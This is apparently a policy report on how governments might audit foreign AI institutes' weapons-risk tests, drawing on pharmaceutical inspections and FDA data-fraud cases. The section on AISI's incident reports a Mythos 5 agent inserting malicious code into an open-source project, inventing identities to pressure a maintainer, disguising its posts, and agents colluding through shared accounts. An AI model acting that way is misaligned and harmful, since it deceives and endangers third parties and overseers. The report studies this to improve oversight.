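For factories, ICMRA ranked sites by how difficult they are to observe from a distance:

| Type of site or work | Difficulty of observing it remotely |
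|---|---|
| Office of an importer that contracts out all its work | Very low |
| Site that only puts medicines into their outer packaging | Fairly low |
| Factory that makes a single product | Moderate |
| Production of medicines from blood | High |
| Production under sterile conditions | Very high |

An AI institute that tests models with question sets would probably be near the top of this table, and one that runs a laboratory study with human participants would be further down.

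The cameras caused many of the problems. Wi-Fi and phone signals failed in walk-in refrigerators and rooms full of instruments. An inspector who would normally glance at a ceiling for damage, or at a dish of bacteria in an incubator, had to tell the camera operator where to point and when to focus. Following complicated piping took even longer. Inspectors could not smell anything, might not hear an alarm, and wondered whether they would have missed important features of a building they had never visited. At clinics running early drug trials, a remote inspector could not press the emergency call button to see if anyone came.

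Interviews were also less effective. Inspectors could not fully read body language, and a delay before an answer gave staff time to prepare it. Inspectors also could not always see who else was in the room or whether someone was censoring the replies. When a document arrived late, they could not be sure nobody had interfered with it. A remote inspection took about as much working time as a visit, but was spread over more days because of time zones, translation and slow responses to requests.

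Regulators therefore decided case by case whether to inspect remotely. They considered how recently inspectors had visited the site, what the visit had found, and whether the company had ever supplied potentially misleading information. Japan similarly requires a laboratory to have passed a recent inspection to qualify for a remote one. If a remote inspection was unsuitable, regulators postponed the inspection or did a hybrid one, reading documents remotely and then visiting the site to check what they could not see.

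ICMRA concluded that remote inspection had maintained at least minimal oversight during the pandemic but would not fully replace on-site inspection. EMA (2021) described it as a possible complement to on-site inspection and said regulators still had to define how far to use it outside an emergency.

These conclusions are the inspectors' collective judgement, based on discussion and what they called relatively limited experience. They may also be inclined to value visits because inspecting factories is their job. Neither ICMRA's review nor EFPIA's survey of drug companies compares the faults that inspectors found remotely with those they found on site, so neither measures how much remote methods miss.

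A fair comparison of remote and on-site inspection would be difficult to arrange. Regulators tended to choose remote assessment for simpler sites with good records, where they would expect fewer faults. If inspectors later visited the same factory, the company might already have corrected its faults, and the inspectors would know from the earlier report where to look. A better design would have two teams examine the same factory in the same week, one remotely and one on site, and compare their findings only at the end. This would need to be repeated at many factories, including some with known problems.

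Agreements between countries to recognise one another's inspections did not necessarily cover remote ones. ICMRA considered it essential for partner regulators to keep their methods consistent.

### What regulators did once they could travel

ICMRA's group intended PIC/S, the co-operation scheme whose checklist European auditors use, to develop guidance for factory inspections. EFPIA lists the resulting document, dated 1 January 2025, as guidance on "remote assessments", so PIC/S seems to have avoided the disputed word. ICMRA has also piloted joint hybrid inspections by several regulators and published a summary in March 2025.

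Most regulators have returned to on-site inspections. In EFPIA's survey of 2025 inspections, about 95% of domestic inspections and 75% of foreign ones took place on site, and the foreign share had been stable for three years. The survey describes live remote inspection as "not relevant currently". Companies reported 36 document-only inspections, down from 111 in 2024. Turkey and Japan did most of these, and some may have been little more than requests for paperwork with an application or a licence renewal.

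The figures for document-only inspections are unreliable. EFPIA checked its data with one agency over three years and found that it had captured only about 37% of that agency's inspections. If that share were the same everywhere, the 36 reports would represent about 97 inspections. Changes in what companies chose to report could also explain part of the fall.

EFPIA wants fewer visits and has asked regulators to choose between on-site, remote and document inspections according to risk. Its survey found that visits are again the norm, a finding that is more credible because the industry wanted a different result. The survey also suggests that regulators who want to avoid a trip are now more likely to use another authority's report than to hold a video inspection. They may trust an inspector who has been inside the factory more than what they can see themselves on video.

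### FDA records requests

The FDA has kept one remote method in regular use, which is to request a drug manufacturer's records under its legal powers without visiting. The agency has also revised its instructions for inspections before a drug's approval. According to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*, the new version emphasises risk in deciding whether an inspection is necessary and clarifies the use of alternatives.

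Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), two consultants, counted 303 FDA warning letters about drugs and biological products in fiscal 2025. Inspections led to 135 of these letters, and records requests led to 22. Most of the others came from reviews of websites, labels and advertising.

Records alone can reveal serious failures. *FDA Warning Letter*, an article on a trade website, describes an October 2025 letter to a Chinese manufacturer of non-prescription drugs. The manufacturer's records showed that it had not adequately tested finished products for identity and strength, and had no stability studies to support its expiry dates. The FDA also asked foreign manufacturers about their tests for diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. Citeline's *Foreign OTC Firms Fail US FDA Review Of Records* reports that six companies supplied records and received warnings about their testing, while four did not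 reply. The six companies had neglected testing but had not hidden it. A company that invented the missing results would be harder to catch by reviewing its records.

In 2026 Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical, a Chinese manufacturer of non-prescription drugs, tested what happens when a company ignores a request. FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. The company re-registered with the FDA in June 2025 and resumed shipments to the United States the next month.
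2. On 20 January 2026 the FDA emailed a request for records to the company and its American agent. Neither answered.
3. The FDA asked again on 4 February. The agent requested an extension to 5 March, but the FDA allowed only until 17 February and heard nothing more.
4. On 2 March it sent a written request, and the courier confirmed delivery.
5. On 3 June it placed all the company's drugs on an import alert, and on 15 June it sent a warning letter.

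The FDA did not need visas or the Chinese government's help to do this. But it took four and a half months to impose the penalty, and even then it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" at the factory.

Other companies have failed to co-operate. The FDA warned a Brazilian company for not responding to a records request (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*). In 2023 a Chinese company replied, after repeated requests, that it was "not prepared to allow the FDA to audit and inspect" (*Three FDA Warning Letters due to Unanswered Requests for Records*). The FDA had already put the company's products on the import alert for companies that refuse inspection.

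### Fabricated data from Chinese testing laboratories

Cases since 2024 involving medical devices, such as implants and surgical staplers, give better evidence of what documents can reveal about deliberate fraud. Before the FDA lets a company sell a device, the agency may ask for evidence that the materials don't poison cells, irritate skin or cause fever. Companies often pay outside laboratories to test the materials on cells and animals.

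On 20 February 2024 the FDA warned the industry that more and more laboratories were producing data that were "fabricated, duplicated from other device submissions, or otherwise unreliable", as RAPS reported. Six days later FDA investigators began inspecting Mid-Link, a laboratory in Tianjin. In March they went on to SDWH, a laboratory connected to Soochow University in Suzhou, according to FDA (2024). An agency can notice duplicated data only by comparing submissions, so the FDA had presumably compared some before these visits.

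The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* now lists three laboratories that copied results or created false or otherwise invalid data: Mid-Link, SDWH and CCIC Huatongwei, also in Suzhou. The FDA rejects every study from these laboratories until they have dealt with the problem.

#### What the FDA found by comparing documents

The FDA attributed its case against Mid-Link to "data analyses". In its February 2025 letter to the laboratory, the FDA (2025) described three main findings. Tests of whether materials poison cells gave identical or nearly identical results on different dates. Different groups of guinea pigs, tested on different dates, had identical sets of starting weights. In a study of a surgical stapling product in pigs, the bleeding scores and weight gains were implausible.

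Matching weights are strong evidence because a full set of matches is very unlikely to occur by chance. If each guinea pig were equally likely to have any of 50 weights, the chance that ten animals in a second group would match the first ten, in order, would be 1 in 50¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷. Real weights cluster around an average, which makes matches more likely, but a complete set would still be far too unlikely to attribute to chance.

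The FDA found similar patterns at CCIC Huatongwei. In its June 2026 letter to the laboratory, the FDA (2026) listed identical tissue findings in rabbit studies of different device components, and identical handwritten observation records in different mouse studies. Some guinea pigs gained weight at an almost constant rate. In many rabbit studies, staff recorded no abnormalities, although surgery normally causes at least some bleeding or inflammation. The agency also determined that staff had used photocopied or pre-filled observation sheets in many studies.

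Two identical handwritten pages are almost conclusive evidence of fraud, because nobody writes a page exactly the same way twice. Weight gains that form a straight line are suspicious only if animals don't normally grow that way, so an auditor would need a biologist to assess them.

#### What the FDA found by visiting

FDA's *Mid-Link Testing Company, Ltd* (2024), the warning letter that followed the Tianjin visit, describes two very different discoveries. The first, in the records, was that several animals in the same study had gained exactly 0.5 grams between weighings. When the investigators asked, the laboratory's president and a study director both agreed that this was not possible. The study director explained that when technicians couldn't get a stable reading, they added a certain amount to the previous day's weight.

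The pattern was visible in the data, and the laboratory's internal investigation had already reached the same explanation. An auditor could have learned this from the investigation file without going to Tianjin, but only if the auditor knew the file existed and the laboratory handed it over.

The second discovery did depend on the visit. In a skin allergy test, bandages were supposed to hold the test material against the guinea pigs' skin. Investigators saw in the cages that some bandages had fallen off into the bedding, while others had become so tight that the animals did not appear to be breathing normally. None of this was in the study records. A finished report could have stated that the animals had no allergic reaction, and a reader would not have known that the material had lost contact with their skin.

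The FDA inspected the CCIC Huatongwei laboratory in January 2025, according to the agency's *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025). The laboratory later blamed the identical tissue findings on a pathologist who had resigned. During the visit, however, investigators had seen in the original records that the study director also signed off on the pathology, so the FDA refused to blame one person. An auditor could have checked this remotely with complete copies of the signed records.

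At a fourth laboratory, investigators reviewed 67 studies during another January 2025 visit. According to a newsletter by the consultancy The FDA Group, the investigators found data that staff had created afterwards and records of overlapping work that would have been physically impossible.

*FDA cites drug firms for CGMP violations, failing to provide records* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes the clearest example of fraud that took a visit to detect. During an inspection of the Indian drugmaker Wizcure Pharmaa, an investigator saw microbes growing on test plates in an incubator. The next day, plates with the same identification had no growth. Managers and a microbiologist confirmed that the company had thrown away the originals and replaced them. A remote reviewer would have seen only the record of a clean result.

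| Problem | How the FDA found it | Could documents alone have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical results on different dates at Mid-Link | Comparing test reports | Yes |
| Identical handwritten records at CCIC Huatongwei | Comparing test reports | Yes |
| Invented weight gains at Mid-Link | Records and questions during a visit | Yes, though the explanation required an interview or an internal file |
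| Bandages lying in the cages at Mid-Link | Looking into the cages | No |
| Replaced test plates at Wizcure | Looking into an incubator on two successive days | No |

#### How far the comparison goes

Of these cases, Mid-Link comes closest to testing both methods on one site. The FDA treated the two sets of problems separately, and told the laboratory that its replies to the warning letter were not directly relevant to the copied data. The visit and the data analysis therefore each added something. But this is only one laboratory, and the agency did not set out to compare methods. It chose the studies it inspected, and its investigators may already have had reasons for suspicion.

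Document comparison also worked under favourable conditions. Many device companies used the same few laboratories and sent the reports to the FDA, which could compare dozens of them. Each of Mid-Link's customers might have seen only one plausible report. The forgers were also careless enough to copy sets of weights exactly. If they had added a little random variation to each weight, the FDA would have needed subtler statistics or access to the original records.

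A country that receives one or two reports from a foreign AI institute would have far less to compare than the FDA did.

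## Access between national AI institutes, 2024 to 2026

National AI institutes have tested a few models together since 2024 and have told one another about their methods and results. No institute is known to have opened its records to an auditor from a foreign government. In September 2026, the United States asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, AISI, until American agencies had tested them.

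### Joint tests since 2024

The American and British institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. They said they intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and share information in line with national law. AISI announced that the agreement would also let them share access to models and transfer expert staff, though in the memorandum the two institutes promised only to "explore" personnel exchanges.

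That year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that each ran its own tests of the model's abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. But they shared initial findings and helped each other with methods and interpretation. According to NIST, both had only a limited period of access, and they gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model.

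Testing a model with a partner is a useful check and costs less than an audit. But each of these institutes started from its own raw logs, whereas an auditor would start from the partner's. Both institutes could also have missed the same ability in the model in the little time they had.

The institutes published only part of what they knew. AISI said in February 2024 that it would publish only selected results and would keep the details of its methods confidential because revealing them could allow manipulation. Confidentiality protects a test from developers who might train a model to pass it, but it also meant that a third country could not check the conclusions in the two institutes' o1 report.

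The international network of institutes has run joint exercises with more members and less sensitive material. The first, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. In a later exercise on AI agents, which AISI described in July 2025, Singapore's institute led tests in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led tests on cybersecurity. The members wanted to learn how to test agents, so they cared more about the problems they met than about the models' scores. Such an exercise can reveal that two institutes would mark the same transcript differently, but not whether either of them made a mistake in a confidential weapons-risk test.

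The American and British institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. This test may have been easier to arrange than those of 2024 because no American company had to trust a foreign government with an unreleased product.

### The 2026 dispute over British access

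AISI depends on developers to give it models voluntarily, and during 2026 the American government began to influence that choice. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government had also blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

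In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The company said the model was available only to some American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day.

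Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and was existing policy for every new frontier model (also reported in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

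Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, according to Politico. Neither company would comment. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, linked the request to the White House's wider concern about the cybersecurity risks of more capable models.

AISI kept some access to American models. On 28 September it published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It could presumably also have used any model as an ordinary customer, but only after public release and with safeguards on.

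On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the story and noted that representatives of Trump and the two companies had not immediately responded to Reuters. In early December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) described an AISI test in which two OpenAI models broke into a hardened practice network where nobody had planted a way in. AISI was evidently testing powerful American models again, though this alone doesn't establish that it received them before release.

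The restriction lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which argues that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. The American government seems to have needed only an unpublished request, not a formal order, to interrupt access. The public learned of the request and its reversal from newspapers.

### What an auditor would ask for

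A foreign auditor at an American institute would want the test logs as well as the model, and some of those logs would record working attacks on real software. If the White House hesitated to share a model before American systems were secure, it would have at least as much reason to withhold those logs.

However, the official objected to the timing. The White House wanted the United States to test first, and did not say that Britain should never have the models. An audit after the American review, and after companies had fixed the weaknesses found in it, would fit that policy, but B might then discover a mistake only after the model had gone on sale.

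OpenAI, an American developer, has already accepted a short audit of this kind from a private group. In July 2026 its agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and co-ordinated it on their own message board. Two people from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying how the agents had behaved and reasoned. They published their findings by the end of August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

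The reviewers stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A foreign auditor could include a similar statement to help readers of a redacted report, who usually can't tell whether the missing parts would change their minds. In this case, though, OpenAI chose to give the reviewers access to its own records.

### The British institute's incident

While AISI was testing American models in July 2026, some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI published its account the following month in its *Incident Report* (2026).

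AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. To measure what the models could do at their best, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to stop cyber misuse. AISI said these choices had been common practice in evaluations of frontier models.

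AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates come from one difficult task and are weak evidence of how either model behaves elsewhere.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An agent also left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

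The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring specifically for the evaluation as it ran.

AISI also found errors in the test. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. The institute thought this might have encouraged the attacks, but the faulty prompt could not fully explain them because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. The institute had never told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that the institute's technical report listed five possible contributing factors.

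AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made three promised changes and could resume most of its work:

- it had tightened controls on agents' internet access;
- it had introduced monitoring of evaluations while they run;
- it had reassessed how it designs evaluations and the environments in which they take place.

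Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the changes, and AISI said more work remained. For part of September, AISI had suspended its riskiest cyber tests and could not get some new American models.

### Why a foreign state might want to check

The incident gives other governments two reasons to take an interest in how AISI works. The first is safety outside Britain, since the maintainer of an open-source project may live anywhere and companies around the world may use the code. The second applies particularly to the United States, whose companies had given AISI their models with safeguards turned off.

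A misconfigured prompt that makes a task seem impossible could also make the results inaccurate by lowering a model's score. The same kind of error in a weapons-risk test might lead the institute to report that a model was less dangerous than it really was. AISI did not say that this had happened, but it is now adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable. A foreign auditor would ask whether earlier tests had passed similar checks.

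An inspection before July might not have prevented the incident. Inspectors could easily have learned that the agents had open internet access and that nobody was monitoring them live. But inspectors from institutes with the same practices might have regarded both as normal. An inspector from another field, such as someone who designs containment for dangerous microbes, might have been more likely to object.

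### How far disclosure replaced an audit

AISI did much of what an auditor would have done. It reviewed all 122 runs by scanning the transcripts with software and having experts read them, and it published the number of failures. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved, and it began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. A foreign government that asked for a list of failed runs after an ordinary test would probably have received less information.

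But AISI decided what counted as an unsanctioned action and how serious each one was, and outsiders can't repeat the count without the transcripts. They also can't tell how many other runs had misconfigured prompts, or whether the errors changed any published score. An auditor with access to the full set could answer both questions in a few days.

The incident was also difficult to keep secret. A maintainer had rejected the code, a member of the public had opened some of it in an isolated environment, and AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. By contrast, nobody outside an institute would notice a faulty biology test. AISI's openness about the incident is a good sign about its culture, but weaker evidence that it would disclose a mistake nobody else could see.

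Anthropic analysed the model's behaviour in the same events, separately from the follow-up study that AISI (2026) published in October. AISI also said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, although they had not yet settled its scope. METR is a private American organisation, so an outside body would be examining a national institute with that institute's consent. Another government could learn a good deal from the review if METR examined the test records as well as the security failures. However, that government would have no say in what METR examined and could not require METR to answer follow-up questions.

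### Secrecy law

An institute that agrees to a foreign audit still can't show the auditor everything. The United States normally shares classified information with foreign officials only if their government has agreed to protect it, they have a need to know it, and the agency that produced it approves. Several agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, so a single finding might depend on information from all of them, and any one could refuse to release its part.

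This affects the tests in which national institutes have the greatest advantage. AISI wrote in 2024 that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national-security information in their tests. For example, an institute might know from intelligence reports which step a group failed at when it tried to make a toxin, and ask whether a model could help with that step. The question would be much better than one from a textbook, but the institute could not explain why without revealing the intelligence.

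American law treats nuclear weapons information even more strictly. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which is secret from the moment it exists unless the government decides otherwise. The government may share it with another country only under an agreement made for that purpose.

Britain has the broadest agreement with the United States on sharing nuclear information. Signed in 1958, it allows the two countries to exchange information on weapon design and for purposes such as defence planning and assessing an enemy's nuclear capabilities. It was not written with AI tests in mind. The two governments could perhaps argue that it covers judging whether a model would help an enemy build a bomb, but they would have to agree on this first. Britain could not then pass the information to a third country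 without American permission. Canada has a narrower agreement with the United States, and China has none that covers weapons.

In a test of an AI model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the answers may be more sensitive than the questions, because a specialist must know the correct design to judge whether the model's version would work. An auditor without access to Restricted Data could count the questions and confirm that the specialist had marked every answer, but could not check whether the marks were correct. Managed access of the kind arms inspectors negotiate would help only if the auditor were willing to trust the specialist.

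Company secrets are easier to handle, since the company can consent to their disclosure. An American official who discloses a company's trade secrets without consent or other legal authority commits a crime under the federal Trade Secrets Act. CAISI does not appear to have the FDA's power to share such secrets with trusted foreign regulators. A developer that disliked a foreign audit of AISI could stop supplying AISI with models.

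Developers reasonably worry that each additional visitor is another route for theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), from a British defence research institute, calls for shared access rules that would protect models from theft, tampering and use by hostile states. It compares kinds of access with the risks they create and proposes common access tiers. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in tight limits. The approach would still suit auditors, who often need a test's records but not the model's weights.

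A ban on access for foreign nationals, like the one Bloomberg reported, could prevent a British inspector from using the model even in an American government building with American staff watching.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has the clearest legal power to test a developer's model. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Office can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

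With these powers, the AI Office does not need to rely on CAISSI's finding. If it doubts the finding, it can ask the developer for documents and retest the model, provided it has enough specialists. If the two results differ, it cannot check CAISSI's logs for the reason, because its powers apply to developers.

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a testing body outside the EU to assess AI systems under the Act if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets European requirements or an equivalent standard. The provision applies to bodies that check "high-risk" systems, such as some used for biometric identification. It does not cover government tests of whether a general-purpose model helps people make weapons.

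The provision could still serve as a model, because it makes recognition depend on an agreement that could include audits. The Commission must already investigate when it has reason to doubt the competence of one of the EU's own assessment bodies, and a similar clause for foreign bodies would let it inspect them for cause. The Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. But national security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so the EU could not decide alone who may see a classified weapons-risk test.

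### Three relationships compared

Governments have taken these steps so far:

| | US and UK | UK and Canada | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for co-operation | Memorandum of April 2024 | Partnership of May 2024, renewed in October 2026 | Dialogue announced in September 2026 |
| Testing by the two institutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 | Exploring co-ordinated evaluations | None announced |
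| Staff exchanges | To be explored under the memorandum | To be explored | None announced |
| Channel for sensitive information | Intelligence and nuclear agreements | Five Eyes channels | A channel for AI incidents |

#### The United States and the United Kingdom

The two institutes already know each other's methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. An auditor who knows the software would need less time to understand another institute's logs. In October 2026, the day after the Telegraph reported the reversal, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which describes CAISSI as a partner. The two countries have also shared secrets for decades.

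The US government might even want an audit itself. AISI is much better funded than CAISI, so CAISI could save a lot of work by relying on British tests. After the July incident, American officials would have good reason to inspect AISI's security first. Britain could then ask for a return visit, much as the EU audited the FDA while the FDA was assessing European inspectorates.

Britain has little to bargain with. It wants early access to American models, and the United States has shown that it can interrupt that access by asking two companies. Pressing for an audit of CAISSI might put that access at risk. CAISSI also has instructions to resist some foreign demands, and it is not obvious what standard an auditor would apply to it. When the administration announced its voluntary testing arrangement earlier in 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which testing standards CAISSI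 would use.

American visits to AISI therefore seem more likely than British visits to CAISI. Any return visit by Britain would probably cover a completed, unclassified test of a model already on sale. National cybersecurity certifiers accept peer visits, which shows that an agency with secrets can allow this limited access.

#### The United Kingdom and Canada

The British and Canadian governments renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and the abilities of new models. They also plan to improve information-sharing, using Five Eyes intelligence channels (shared with the United States, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports. They are still only exploring staff exchanges and co-ordinated evaluations.

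A staff exchange could lead to an audit. A Canadian who worked at AISI for six months would see how the testers handle a failed run or an awkward result when nobody is preparing for inspectors. But the visitor would be working for AISI, which would decide which projects they joined and expect confidentiality afterwards, so they might not be free to report faults to Canada. To turn an exchange into an audit, the governments would have to agree that the visitor could choose which files to read and send a report home.

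Britain and Canada have few political reasons to refuse each other access. Neither is trying to slow the other's AI industry, and both want standards that "enable recognition" of good security practices. Canada could gain a lot from relying on British tests, because few institutes have as much access to unreleased models as Britain's.

The United States may be the obstacle, because most of the unreleased models AISI tests come from American companies, and a Canadian auditor in London would be reading those companies' secrets. The companies might object, and after September AISI would be unwise to let the auditor in without asking them. Canada and Britain could avoid the problem by starting with a model whose weights are public. They would learn whether a Canadian auditor could reproduce a British result from the logs, and no developer could block the exercise.

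Governments may be least inclined to audit friendly governments, even though these are the easiest to audit. Close allies often accept each other's work because checking it seems rude or unnecessary. AISI made similar agreements with Australia and Germany in 2026, and the governments spoke of collaboration and shared findings.

#### The United States and China

Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

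The incident channel could be useful in a case like AISI's. If an agent under test in California attacked a company in Shanghai, American officials could warn China before it mistook the attack for a deliberate one. But China would have only the American account. It might reasonably ask for the logs, and a limited for-cause inspection could begin with that request, as both governments would want to show that the attack was accidental.

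Beijing's decision to admit American accounting inspectors shows that it can accept intrusive checks when it has a strong enough reason. China and the United States would also both suffer if a terrorist group used a model to make a biological weapon. They could start with tests of safeguards, which involve fewer secrets than tests of how much weapons information a model can provide.

For now, neither the United States nor China relies on the other's weapons-risk tests, so neither has much reason to audit them. The United States can download and test many of the leading Chinese models, as it did with Kimi K3, but China can't do the same with the best American models. China would therefore gain more from an exchange of test records, and American officials would probably suspect that it wanted the records for their technical content.

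It is also unclear whom an American team would visit. China's counterpart to the national institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a group of universities and research bodies and does not belong to the international network. The team would probably have to negotiate with each body whose work it wanted to see. A Chinese team visiting CAISI would find the records in one office, but several security agencies could object to showing them.

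## What each kind of audit could show about an AI weapons-risk test

No government has announced an audit of a foreign AI institute's weapons-risk test, so the following example is invented. Country A's institute wants to know whether a new model helps untrained people carry out a laboratory procedure, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. It runs a controlled study and publishes these results:

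- 200 people completed the study, half with the model and half with only internet search.
- 18 of 100 people succeeded with the model, and 15 of 100 without it.
- The uplift was 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to +13.

Before the study, the institute decided that an uplift of 15 points or more would be meaningful. The whole interval is below 15, so the institute reports "no meaningful uplift". Country B wants to rely on this finding and asks to audit it. Country A could offer the report alone, the full records, remote use of the model, or a visit.

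### The report alone

B can redo the arithmetic and confirm that the standard error, about 5.2 points, gives the published interval. A's conclusion also follows from its numbers, because if the true uplift were 15 points, a sound study would produce an interval entirely below 15 only about one time in 40.

Real results can be harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 people, the largest public study of this kind. In the main sequence of tasks, 5.2% of people succeeded with AI models and 6.6% without them. So few succeeded that the true success rate with models could have been anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the rate without them. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the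 effect.

B would also look for missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, developed after consulting 23 experts. It is mainly for question sets, but much of it applies to a controlled study. A report should name the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities. It should also state what result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the testers wrote this down beforehand. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report could meet every item and still rest on bad data.

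B can use declarations of interest to decide where to look for outside influence. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, discloses that OpenAI provided technical help and access to its models. Such help is often unavoidable, and a declaration can't show whether the help affected the result.

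One word in A's report should make B suspicious. A writes that 200 people "completed" the study but doesn't give the number who started.

### The full records

B now receives the study plan, list of participants, grading sheets, transcripts of conversations with the model, and computer logs. B compares these records with the report in a study audit, like those that chemical regulators carry out.

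The list shows that 220 people started, 110 in each group. The institute excluded ten from each group for missing too many sessions. Seven of the ten from the model group had succeeded, but only one of the ten from the internet group. These eight had finished early and stopped coming, so the attendance rule treated them as dropouts.

Hong and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting people who finished all the tasks early as having completed the trial. Exclusions did affect the result on one task, where the model group's advantage was not statistically significant among all 153 participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the 128 who met the attendance rule (P = 0.025). They published both figures, but an institute that wanted a particular answer could have published only one.

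The grading sheets show a second problem in the invented study, which is that the grader knew which group each person was in. B's scientists recheck the photographs and instrument readings without knowing the groups. They find that four of the 16 successes in the internet group did not meet the written standard, compared with one of the 25 in the model group. The grader had been more lenient with the internet group, which hid part of the uplift.

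| | Success with the model | Success without it | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | 18 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 3 points | −7 to +13 |
| After restoring the excluded people | 25 of 110 | 16 of 110 | 8 points | −2 to +18 |
| After correcting the grading | 24 of 110 | 12 of 110 | 11 points | +1 to +21 |

The interval now includes 15 points, so A can no longer rule out meaningful uplift. B hasn't shown meaningful uplift either, since the best estimate is still below 15.

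B should also check the dates of any changes to the plan. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after their trial ended, but before the researchers knew who had used the models. An auditor would want proof that the change came before they knew, because researchers who had seen the results could use the same change to erase an unwelcome difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers not to change their measures during a study and, if they must, to report both analyses.

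Logs can show which models people used. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial received newly released OpenAI and Anthropic models in its last few weeks, so the result describes a changing mixture of models. Logs can also show whether the comparison group secretly used AI, which would make the measured uplift too small. Four of the 76 people in that trial's internet group admitted to using AI occasionally. Logs may also reveal a faulty task, like the cyber test that AISI accidentally made impossible to solve.

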